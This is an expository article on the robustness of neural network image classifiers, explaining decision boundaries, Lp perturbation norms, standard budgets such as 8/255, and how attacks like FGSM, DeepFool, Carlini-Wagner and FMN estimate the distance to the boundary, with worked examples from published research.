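# Decision boundaries and perturbation norms as measures of neural network robustness

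## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Each possible input is a point in a space, which the network divides into regions, one for each label. The surfaces between the regions are the network's decision boundaries. To make the network err, an attacker has to move an input across one of these boundaries, and a norm measures the length of that move. Robustness here means the network's ability to keep giving the correct label when somebody alters the input. A common measure of it is the distance from the input to the nearest boundary.

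### From an image to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test dataset, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) lists the pixels row by row and divides each value by 255, which gives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The image is then a point with 784 coordinates. A colour image from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point with 3,072 coordinates. The input space is the space with one axis for each of these numbers. Brightening one greyscale pixel a little moves the point a little along one axis. Almost all points in the input space look like static, but the network assigns labels to those too.

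The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class from the coordinates. The class with the highest logit is the label. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which converts logits to probabilities. In the notation of *IPGuard* (2019), a paper on fingerprinting networks to protect their owners' rights, the probability of class i is exp(Z_i) divided by the sum of exp(Z_j) over all classes, where Z stands for the logits. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the label is also the class with the highest probability. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

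Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x at which f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i(x) is the logit of class i. With more than two classes, two logits can tie without being the highest. At an input with logits of 5, 2 and 2, for example, the second and third classes tie, but a small step in any direction doesn't change the label because the first class leads by a wide margin. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) therefore requires that the tied logits also be the highest, and *Dynamics to decision* (2026) likewise excludes lower ties from what it calls the active boundary.

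### A line in the plane, and what depth and dimension change

A classifier whose inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, can be drawn in the plane. If it has two classes, A and B, and each logit is a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ plus a constant, then the difference between the logits has the same form, for example F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The classifier assigns label A where F is negative and B where F is positive, and the boundary F(x) = 0 is a straight line across the square of possible inputs. At the input (0.4, 0.2), F is −3. The shortest path from this input to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and its length is |F| divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.6. The path ends at (0.76, 0.68), where F = 2.28 + 2.72 − 5 = 0.

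The division makes the distance independent of the scale of the weights and the constant. Multiplying both by ten changes F at the same input to −30, which softmax turns into a far more confident answer, but the line does not move and the distance is still 0.6. A network can therefore be confident about an input that is very close to its boundary. Paiton and colleagues write that a classifier can be described entirely by its boundaries, which is true of its labels but not of its confidence.

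A third class adds two more lines along which two classes have equal logits. The three lines normally cross at one point, where all three logits are equal. Only half of each line separates two regions, because along the other half the remaining class has the highest logit.

The last layer of a deep network works in a similar way, computing the logits as weighted sums of the numbers it receives from the earlier layers. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) explains that, in the space of those numbers, the boundary between any two classes is flat and includes only the points where their logits tie for highest. But the earlier layers are not linear, so the same boundary can bend in pixel space. The formula for the distance to a line no longer applies, and finding the nearest boundary point becomes an optimisation problem. According to Paiton and colleagues, solving it exactly is infeasible for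 a deep network. Attack algorithms approximate the answer instead.

The dimension of the input space matters as much as depth. With two inputs the boundary is a curve, but for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 inputs, it is a 3,071-dimensional surface that no one can view whole. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows, for a linear score w·x, that small changes to many coordinates also add up. Adding a vector δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the score changes most when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The change is then εmn, where n is the number of coordinates and m is the mean absolute weight. If m is 0.1 and ε is 1/255, the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, the score changes by 0.0008 with two coordinates and by 1.2 with 3,072.

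Random changes of the same size mostly cancel each other out. In their survey *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) report that noise in a random direction has to be on the order of √d times longer than the best-chosen change to cross the decision boundary, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. So a network can withstand heavy random noise and still have a boundary very close in some direction. It is disputed whether the linear argument explains adversarial examples in deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its altered copy lie in different linear pieces of the network, but the argument requires them to lie in the same piece.

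### Crossing the boundary on purpose

A perturbation is the vector δ that an attacker adds to an input x. For an image, every coordinate of x + δ must be between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model mislabels it, even though the correct label has not changed. A program can check whether the model's label has changed, but a person has to judge whether the correct label has. Most research avoids this judgement by keeping the perturbation δ small, on the assumption that small changes do not affect the correct label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state this assumption explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

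Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers showed that changing a few words could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. As late as 2013, researchers who built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on 0.025% of the malicious files they tested, but they had designed that strategy in a way that suited linear classifiers.

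Biggio and colleagues replied with an attack made for nonlinear models. It follows the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and stays within a maximum distance of the original file. Their detectors used counts of about 100 keywords in each PDF. Removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, but 5 to 10 additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks at first looked much more robust, because their score was nearly flat over wide areas and the search had no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the files towards legitimate ones allowed the search to progress again.

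In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues came across the same phenomenon without a security problem in mind. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to find out which features of an image a network had learned to use, and expected that a new label would require visible changes to the object or its background. So they searched for the change r of smallest length that, when added to an image x, made the network give x + r a chosen label while keeping every pixel in range. The changes turned out to be almost invisible, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples".

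On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues found that small adversarial perturbations caused far more errors than larger random ones. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel (a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on 5% of them. Adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in another. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples against the first and enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1. The second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of that size.

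A year later Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear argument to design an attack that needs only one gradient computation, which makes it fast enough to run repeatedly during training. This made adversarial training practical. The developer keeps generating perturbed inputs against the current version of the network and trains it to label them correctly. On MNIST, this reduced the network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another, so the gain came from the direction of the perturbations. The 17.9% was measured only against the one-step attack, which Fawzi and colleagues describe as a coarse approximation to the worst case. The general method has lasted, and Paiton and colleagues describe it as widely considered the state-of-the-art defence.

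Figures like these depend on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If a developer claims that a network withstands perturbations up to a length of 1.5, a successful attack using a perturbation of length 3 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is of little use.

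Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of attacker by what they know. A white-box attacker has the network and all its parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the labels or probabilities that come back. A network that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse does not necessarily hold. Biggio and Roli object that black-box attackers usually know more than the term suggests, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what images it learned from. In the PDF experiments, an attacker who trained a substitute detector on only 100 files did nearly as well as one with full knowledge.

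### Why distance became the measure

Test accuracy does not measure this kind of weakness. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which one class of images has a vertical stripe and the other a horizontal one. They add an imperceptibly small constant to every pixel of the first class and subtract it from every pixel of the second. A linear classifier can label every test image correctly using only this constant and ignoring the stripes, but an invisible shift in brightness then changes its answer. A classifier that used the stripe's direction would be just as accurate, but changing its answer would require turning the stripe.

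The two classifiers differ in how far the images lie from the boundary. The boundary distance of a correctly classified input is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label. If length is measured in a straight line, this is the distance from the input to the nearest point on the boundary, and averaging it over the data gives one figure for the whole network. An input withstands every perturbation shorter than its boundary distance, but at least one slightly longer perturbation changes its label, so the distance determines whether an attacker limited to a given perturbation length can succeed. The boundary distance is a property of the network and doesn't depend on the attack used, although estimates of it do. On ImageNet photographs, the perturbations that changed the labels assigned by two well-known networks were on average about 100 times smaller than the images, using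 the same straight-line measure.

Measuring robustness by the smallest change that causes an error has a drawback, because an attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change because they were studying how sensitive a network is. Biggio and colleagues had already observed that a defender can block such a borderline case by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses whatever changes are available to get a confident wrong answer. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They would keep minimal perturbations for studying sensitivity and judge security by attacks that maximise confidence. This seems right about attackers, but the distance to the boundary is still useful, because a network whose boundary lies very close to every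 photograph has a defect whoever is attacking it. The value of a large distance is much less clear.

Three questions follow: how to estimate the distance to the boundary when nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, what the boundary looks like in a space of thousands of dimensions, and what we can conclude from the distance about the security of a deployed system.

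## How Lp norms measure the size of a perturbation

In the two-input classifier described above, the straight-line distance from the input (0.4, 0.2) to the boundary is 0.6. Researchers also measure perturbations in other ways, which give different distances to the same boundary and often a different nearest point on it. The usual measures are the Lp norms, a family of functions that each turn a vector of changes into a single number.

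### Four measures of one vector

For a perturbation δ with d coordinates and a number p of at least 1, the Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

Research on adversarial examples mostly uses p = 1, p = 2 and the limit as p goes to infinity, together with a count called L0. Take the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0):

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, here 0.7. An L1 budget limits the total change, and the attacker can put it all on one coordinate or share it out.
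- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), here 0.5. Squaring makes large changes expensive. A change of 0.2 to one coordinate has the same L2 length as changes of 0.1 to four.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, max |δᵢ|, here 0.4. The attacker can change every coordinate, but none by more than ε. As p grows, the largest term swamps the rest, and at p = 10 the formula already gives 0.402.
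- L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all, here 2. The attacker can change a few coordinates by any amount and must leave the others alone.

The choice of norm affects where in an image a perturbation is hard to see. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows the results of two attacks on a photograph of an ox. The L-infinity attack, which changed the label to "traffic light", left visible marks on the smooth sky. The L0 attack changed only a small set of pixels in the grass, where the changes are hard to see. The paper defines L0 as the number of non-zero entries but later describes it as the number of changed pixels. These definitions agree only for greyscale images, because recolouring one pixel of a colour image can change three entries.

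L0 is not strictly a norm. Multiplying a vector by a constant must multiply its norm by the constant's absolute value, but doubling the perturbation above gives (0.6, −0.8, 0, 0), which still has two non-zero coordinates. For p between 0 and 1, the formula violates the triangle inequality, under which the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. With p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have length 1, but their sum has length 4. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, call these measures quasi-norms and treat them as a softer L0, under which an attacker can replace some pixels entirely and alter others slightly, with the slight changes counting for less. Such attacks had not appeared in practice at the time.

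### The shape of each ball

All perturbations of length ε or less form a ball around the input. In the plane, the L2 ball is a disc, the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees from that position. In three dimensions these become a sphere, a cube and an octahedron. If only one coordinate may change, the L0 "ball" in the plane is a cross of two lines through the input, and only the valid range of pixel values limits their length.

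The boundary distance is the size at which a growing ball first touches the boundary, so it depends on the ball's shape. For a flat boundary, the Lp distance is exactly |F| divided by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) applies this formula inside the regions where a network is linear. In the earlier example, F is −3 and the weights are 3 and 4. The L2 distance is 3/5 = 0.6, as before. The L-infinity distance is 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43, and the attacker reaches the boundary by raising both coordinates by that amount. The L1 distance is 3/4 = 0.75, and the attacker raises only x₂, the coordinate with the larger weight.

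The L-infinity and L1 balls both touch the line at a corner. At a corner of the L-infinity ball, every coordinate has changed by the full ε, while at a corner of the L1 ball, only one coordinate has changed. This is why L-infinity attacks tend to change the whole image a little and L1 attacks tend to change a few places a lot. The L-infinity distance has the sum of the absolute weights in its denominator, which is another form of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument.

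### One perturbation, four lengths

The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. An attacker who changes all 3,072 coordinates by this amount produces a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.031, an L2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, and an L1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. The usual L2 limit is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74. The table shows three perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5, along with the same calculation for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet.

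| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10: all 3,072 coordinates by 2.3/255 | 3,072 | 27.7 | 0.50 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10: 254 coordinates by 8/255 | 254 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10: one coordinate by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 224 × 224 colour image: all 150,528 coordinates by 4/255 | 150,528 | 2,361 | 6.09 | 0.016 |

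The three perturbations with an L2 norm of 0.5 differ by a factor of 55 in both L1 and L-infinity. Two chains of inequalities set the limits of such differences:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂

The left-hand inequalities become equalities when only one coordinate changes, and the right-hand ones when all coordinates change by the same amount. Together they put the L1 norm between one and d times the L-infinity norm, a range that widens with the number of coordinates. An L-infinity norm determines the L2 norm only to within a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger one. The larger image in the table has half the change per coordinate of the first CIFAR-10 row, but 3.5 times the L2 norm and 24 times the L1 norm.

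The inequalities also show whether one ball contains another. For CIFAR-10, the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains the L2 ball only if the L2 radius is at most 0.031, and fits inside the L2 ball only if that radius is at least 1.74. The usual L2 radius of 0.5 lies between these values, so each ball includes perturbations that the other excludes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, calls the L2 budget of 0.5 a weaker threat than 8/255. This is consistent with the fact that networks trained for the L2 budget lose less ordinary accuracy than those trained for the L-infinity budget, but it does not hold for every attack. For example, changing one coordinate by 0.5 is within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

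### Where the usual budgets come from

An early source of the 8/255 budget is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, whose method of adversarial training became standard. They chose the L-infinity ball as a stand-in for visual similarity and called for more comprehensive notions of similarity. Researchers took some time to settle on standard budgets. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 for L-infinity and 0.314 for L2 on CIFAR-10, while *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) described an L2 budget of 0.5 as relatively standard.

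In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed the budgets at 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. They took the values from earlier papers, reasoning that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label. The budgets are therefore based on judgements about images rather than on what real attackers can do. They were still in use in 2026, when Bunzel compared 186 networks at these three values, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 ranking for 8/255.

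Other kinds of image call for different values. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets but 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images, to avoid accidentally changing the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and reports the same overall trends at 8/255, although the robust networks were slightly less accurate on ordinary test images at the higher value.

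An L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so it can stay the same when image size changes. Croce and colleagues therefore apply 4/255 to all their ImageNet classifiers, even though these accept images of different resolutions. L2 and L1 budgets depend on image size. If an image doubles in width and height, the same change per coordinate has twice the L2 norm and four times the L1 norm. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the valid images fill a cube whose diameter is √d in L2 and d in L1, where d is the number of coordinates, and they consider it reasonable to let an L2 budget grow with √d. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* roughly followed that rule. A 224-pixel image is seven times as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, so an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 would scale to 3.5. The paper used 3.5 for a restricted version of ImageNet and 3 for the full set.

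A perturbation budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. An earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but it tested only a one-step attack, so the figure reflected the attack's weakness.

### Errors from scaling, normalisation and clipping

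The meaning of a budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. In one paper, Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) restates the first as 8/255. If somebody enters 8 into a program that expects pixels between 0 and 1, the budget no longer limits the attack. Entering 8/255 where pixels run from 0 to 255 allows a change of only 3% of one brightness step, which disappears when the image is rounded to whole values. Moving from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies L1, L2 and L-infinity norms by 255 but doesn't change L0. An L2 budget of 0.5, for example, becomes 127.5.

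Normalisation causes a less visible error. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an attack that applies the 8/255 limit after this step can change the actual pixels by only 2/255, so the network looks more robust than it is. If the channels have different standard deviations, the L2 ball also becomes an ellipsoid. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) avoid the problem in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* by treating normalisation as part of the classifier, so they measure every perturbation on the image itself.

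Pixel values must also stay within the valid range, from 0 to 1. A white pixel can't get brighter, so an attacker can only use perturbations that lie inside the norm ball and keep the result inside the cube of valid images. An attack that ignores the range can appear to succeed on inputs that are not valid images. The usual fix is to clip any value below 0 or above 1. Clipping is harmless under L-infinity, which limits each coordinate separately. L1 and L2 limit the combined change across all coordinates, so clipping one coordinate wastes change that the attacker could have made in others. This makes the attack look weaker than it should, unless its search accounts for the range and the norm limit together.

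### How rarely attacks in one norm land in another's ball

To measure how much the balls overlap in practice, Croce and Hein ran a standard gradient attack in each norm against ordinarily trained networks and counted how many of the resulting perturbations also fell within the budget of another norm. Their CIFAR-10 budgets were 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity, radii at which no ball contains another.

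| Perturbations found under | Within the budget of | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L1 | L2 | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 | L1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| L2 | L-infinity | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 16% |
| L-infinity | L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros between L1 and L-infinity are striking because most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L-infinity ball. A random point in the CIFAR-10 L1 ball spreads a total change of at most 2 over 3,072 coordinates, an average of less than a fifth of a brightness step each. But L1 attacks move toward the corners of the L1 ball, which are far outside the L-infinity ball. Conversely, an L-infinity attack that changes more than 255 coordinates by the full 2/255 exceeds the L1 budget of 2. The overlap also depends on the radii, as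 the 100% entries for L2 show. On MNIST, the L2 attack spread its budget of 0.3 over so many pixels that none changed by more than 0.1.

A network that withstands every perturbation in the L1 and L-infinity balls could still fail against L2 attacks. Croce and Hein derive the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the edge of both balls. It changes one coordinate by the full L-infinity limit and spreads the rest of the L1 limit evenly over the others. For their CIFAR-10 limits, its L2 norm is about 0.037, well under the L2 limit of 0.1. If the decision boundary is flat and misses both balls, it also misses every straight line between them, which raises the guaranteed L2 distance to about 0.125. This larger guarantee doesn't hold for curved boundaries, and in practice a network trained against one norm can remain weak against another.

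### Spreading out an L1 attack

The absence of overlap could mean that L1 and L-infinity attacks depend on different weaknesses, or only that each attack goes to the nearest corner of its own ball. An experiment by Shirian and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. They kept the L1 budget (4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20 for ImageNet) and added a cap on the change to any single coordinate. They tested three L1 attacks on six ordinarily trained networks, giving 18 settings. In each setting, they lowered the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and looked for the smallest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate.

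In all 18 settings that cap was 32/255 or lower. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%. The low caps are more informative than the 97%, because the selection rule guaranteed that the attacks kept at least 95% of their success. One attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% when no coordinate could change by more than 4/255.

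The capped attacks still succeeded by spreading the change over more coordinates. Shirian and colleagues measured the effective number of changed coordinates as the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, which equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount. The median increase in this number under the cap was 177%. To check that the capped attacks weren't simply using less of the budget, they reran the uncapped attack with the same total change that each successful capped perturbation had used. For one CIFAR-10 network, the median largest change was 0.31 without the cap and 0.06 with it, while the effective number of changed coordinates was 37 without the cap and 90 with it.

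The search has to account for the cap from the start. Applying the cap only afterward repeats the clipping error, with the cap in place of the valid pixel range. When the researchers ran one attack without a cap and then cut its large changes down to 16/255, it succeeded on 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92% when it searched within the cap.

These results suggest that the zeros in Croce and Hein's comparison reflect the particular perturbations the attacks found, and that other perturbations would also have worked. On one CIFAR-100 network, two of the three L1 attacks remained almost as effective under a cap of 2/255, the same L-infinity radius that Croce and Hein used for CIFAR-10. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, since the data and networks differ and the L1 budget was twice as large.

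Results for adversarially trained networks were more mixed. On two networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, one L1 attack fell below the 95% mark at every cap. This would be expected if the training had removed the small, widespread changes and left only the large ones. But a second L1 attack on the same networks did not fall below the mark at caps of 64/255 and 4/255. In the 4/255 case, it succeeded on only 6% of images, too few to say much about the cap.

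A norm budget limits the amount of change but not how it is distributed over the image. With an L1 budget of 4, for example, an attacker can switch four coordinates from 0 to 1 or move 510 coordinates by 2/255, and either attack may work on many networks. An L2 budget leaves the same freedom, and even an L-infinity budget doesn't determine how many coordinates change or in which direction.

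## How attacks estimate the distance to the decision boundary

Computing the norm of a known perturbation takes one line of arithmetic. Finding the shortest perturbation that changes a network's label is much harder, and researchers call it the minimum-norm problem. For an input x with the correct label y, the attacker has to

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to: the label of x + δ is not y, and every coordinate of x + δ is between 0 and 1.

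The length of the solution is the boundary distance. If the network already mislabels x, the solution is δ = 0. In a targeted version, the attacker seeks one particular wrong label, and the boundary distance is the smallest solution length over all the wrong labels. The formula for the distance to a flat boundary does not solve this problem for a deep network, but several attacks use it as a component.

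### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Take a classifier with two classes and the boundary w·x + b = 0. To reach the boundary, the perturbation has to cancel the current score, so w·δ = −(w·x + b). Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given length can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ (Lq norm of w) × (Lp norm of δ), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

No perturbation shorter than |w·x + b| divided by the Lq norm of w can therefore reach the boundary. A perturbation of exactly that length does reach it if it divides the change among the coordinates in the best way, which proves the formula:

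distance in Lp = |w·x + b| / (Lq norm of w)

The Lq norm is called the dual of the Lp norm. The Lq norm of w is the fastest rate at which the score can change per unit of Lp length, and the formula divides the absolute value of the score by this rate. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2.

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Distance | Shortest δ | Boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
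| L2 | L2: 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | (−0.24, −0.32) | (0.76, 0.68) |
| L-infinity | L1: 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (−0.29, −0.29) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| L1 | L-infinity: 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | (0, −0.50) | (1, 0.50) |

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the L-infinity case to a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unperturbed digits and 99% after the worst perturbation of size 0.25. The worst perturbation is known exactly for a linear classifier, so nearly every digit must have been within 0.25 of the boundary.

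### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the formula to deep networks by using it repeatedly. Close to any one point, a network's logits are almost linear, and their gradients take the place of the weights. The algorithm starts at the original input and goes through these steps:

1. Compute the logit of every class, and its gradient, at the current point.
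2. For each class other than the original label, divide the gap between the two logits by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. This estimates the distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Pick the class with the smallest estimate and move to its estimated boundary by the shortest route.
4. If the label has not changed, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Add up the moves and lengthen the total by 2%, because the moves often end on the boundary without crossing it.

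The second step matters because the runner-up class doesn't always have the closest boundary. If the runner-up's score trails the top score by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, its boundary is 1 unit away. If another class trails by 2 but its gap closes at a rate of 5, its boundary is only 0.4 units away.

For a linear classifier, DeepFool's first step gives the exact distance. When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can overestimate the distance. Suppose F(x) = x₂ − x₁² − 0.1 and the input is (0, 1). The gradient there is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight down by 0.9 and lands on the boundary at (0, 0.1). But the boundary curves upward, and the point on it near (0.63, 0.5) is only about 0.81 from the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation, but they believed the perturbations it finds are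 close to the shortest.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. The penalty search that Szegedy and colleagues had used gave 2.4%, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 for DeepFool. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack gave 12%. The last comparison is a little unfair, because that attack is designed for L-infinity, while the researchers measured it in L2 and gave it a single size for the whole dataset, large enough to change 90% of the labels. Still, the one-step attack alone would have made the network seem about five times as robust as DeepFool showed it to be.

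A later attack called FAB also uses linear approximations, but biases its steps towards the original input. In tests on an adversarially trained MNIST network, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) found that the attack was stronger with this bias than without it.

### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

The label constraint is awkward for an optimiser because a label either changes or doesn't. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a penalty. For a target class t, their L2 attack minimises

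‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f = max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0)

The penalty f is positive while some other class scores higher than t and falls to zero when t's score matches the highest of the others. The constant c sets the weight of this penalty in the objective. In the linear example, the score at (1, 1) is 2 and the attacker wants it to reach 0. With c = 0.1, the perturbation that minimizes the objective has length 0.25 and leaves the score at 0.75, so the label does not change. The attack first reaches the boundary at c = 0.16, with a perturbation of length 0.40, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

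For a deep network, nobody knows the right c in advance. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the first steps move quickly towards the target class without keeping the distance small. Carlini and Wagner found c with 20 rounds of binary search, each using up to 10,000 gradient steps. They wrote each pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and searched over v, which keeps every pixel in the valid range. They also started from several random points near the image, because a single descent can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

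The form of the penalty mattered more than the handling of the pixel range. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found that the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which earlier work had mostly used. It depends on softmax probabilities, which barely respond to small changes when the network is confident. Its average gradient was about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single c suited the whole search. Logit differences change much more evenly between these two points.

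### Fast minimum-norm attacks

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, an attack that does not need to search for c. FMN keeps a perturbation δ and a limit ε on the norm of δ, and updates both at every iteration. It uses the margin L, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. L is negative when the network misclassifies the input.

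The first update changes the limit:

- If the attack has not yet found any misclassified point, ε becomes the current norm of δ plus L divided by the dual norm of its gradient. This is the linear formula again, used as a guess at the remaining distance.
- If the current point is misclassified, ε shrinks by a small percentage, to test whether a shorter perturbation would do.
- If the attack has succeeded before but the current point is back on the correct side, ε grows by a small percentage.

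The second update moves δ one gradient step in the direction that lowers L, shortens it to fit within ε, and clips the pixels to the valid range. The point therefore crosses the boundary back and forth as it moves along the boundary towards the original input. The percentages shrink over time to reduce this oscillation. For the linear example, the first estimate of ε is already 0.40.

The same procedure works for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, with a different shortening rule for each. For L0, for instance, it keeps only the largest changes, as many as ε allows. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps and handled the L1 norm much better than its competitors. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds a procedure for tuning FMN's settings, such as the initial step size.

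### Fixed-budget attacks

Many evaluations ask a narrower question: does a misclassified input exist within a given ε? A fixed-budget attack answers it by raising the network's loss as far as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes

x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

If the loss were linear, this would be the best possible L-infinity perturbation, for the same reason that the linear classifier's coordinates all moved by the same amount. In the example with x = (1, 1), a budget of 0.2 moves the input to (0.8, 0.8), where the score is still 0.6 and the attack fails. A budget of 0.3 moves it to (0.7, 0.7), where the score is −0.1 and the attack succeeds. With a deep network, a single long step can jump past a region that the network misclassifies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets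 FGSM never fooled the network on every image, however large they made ε.

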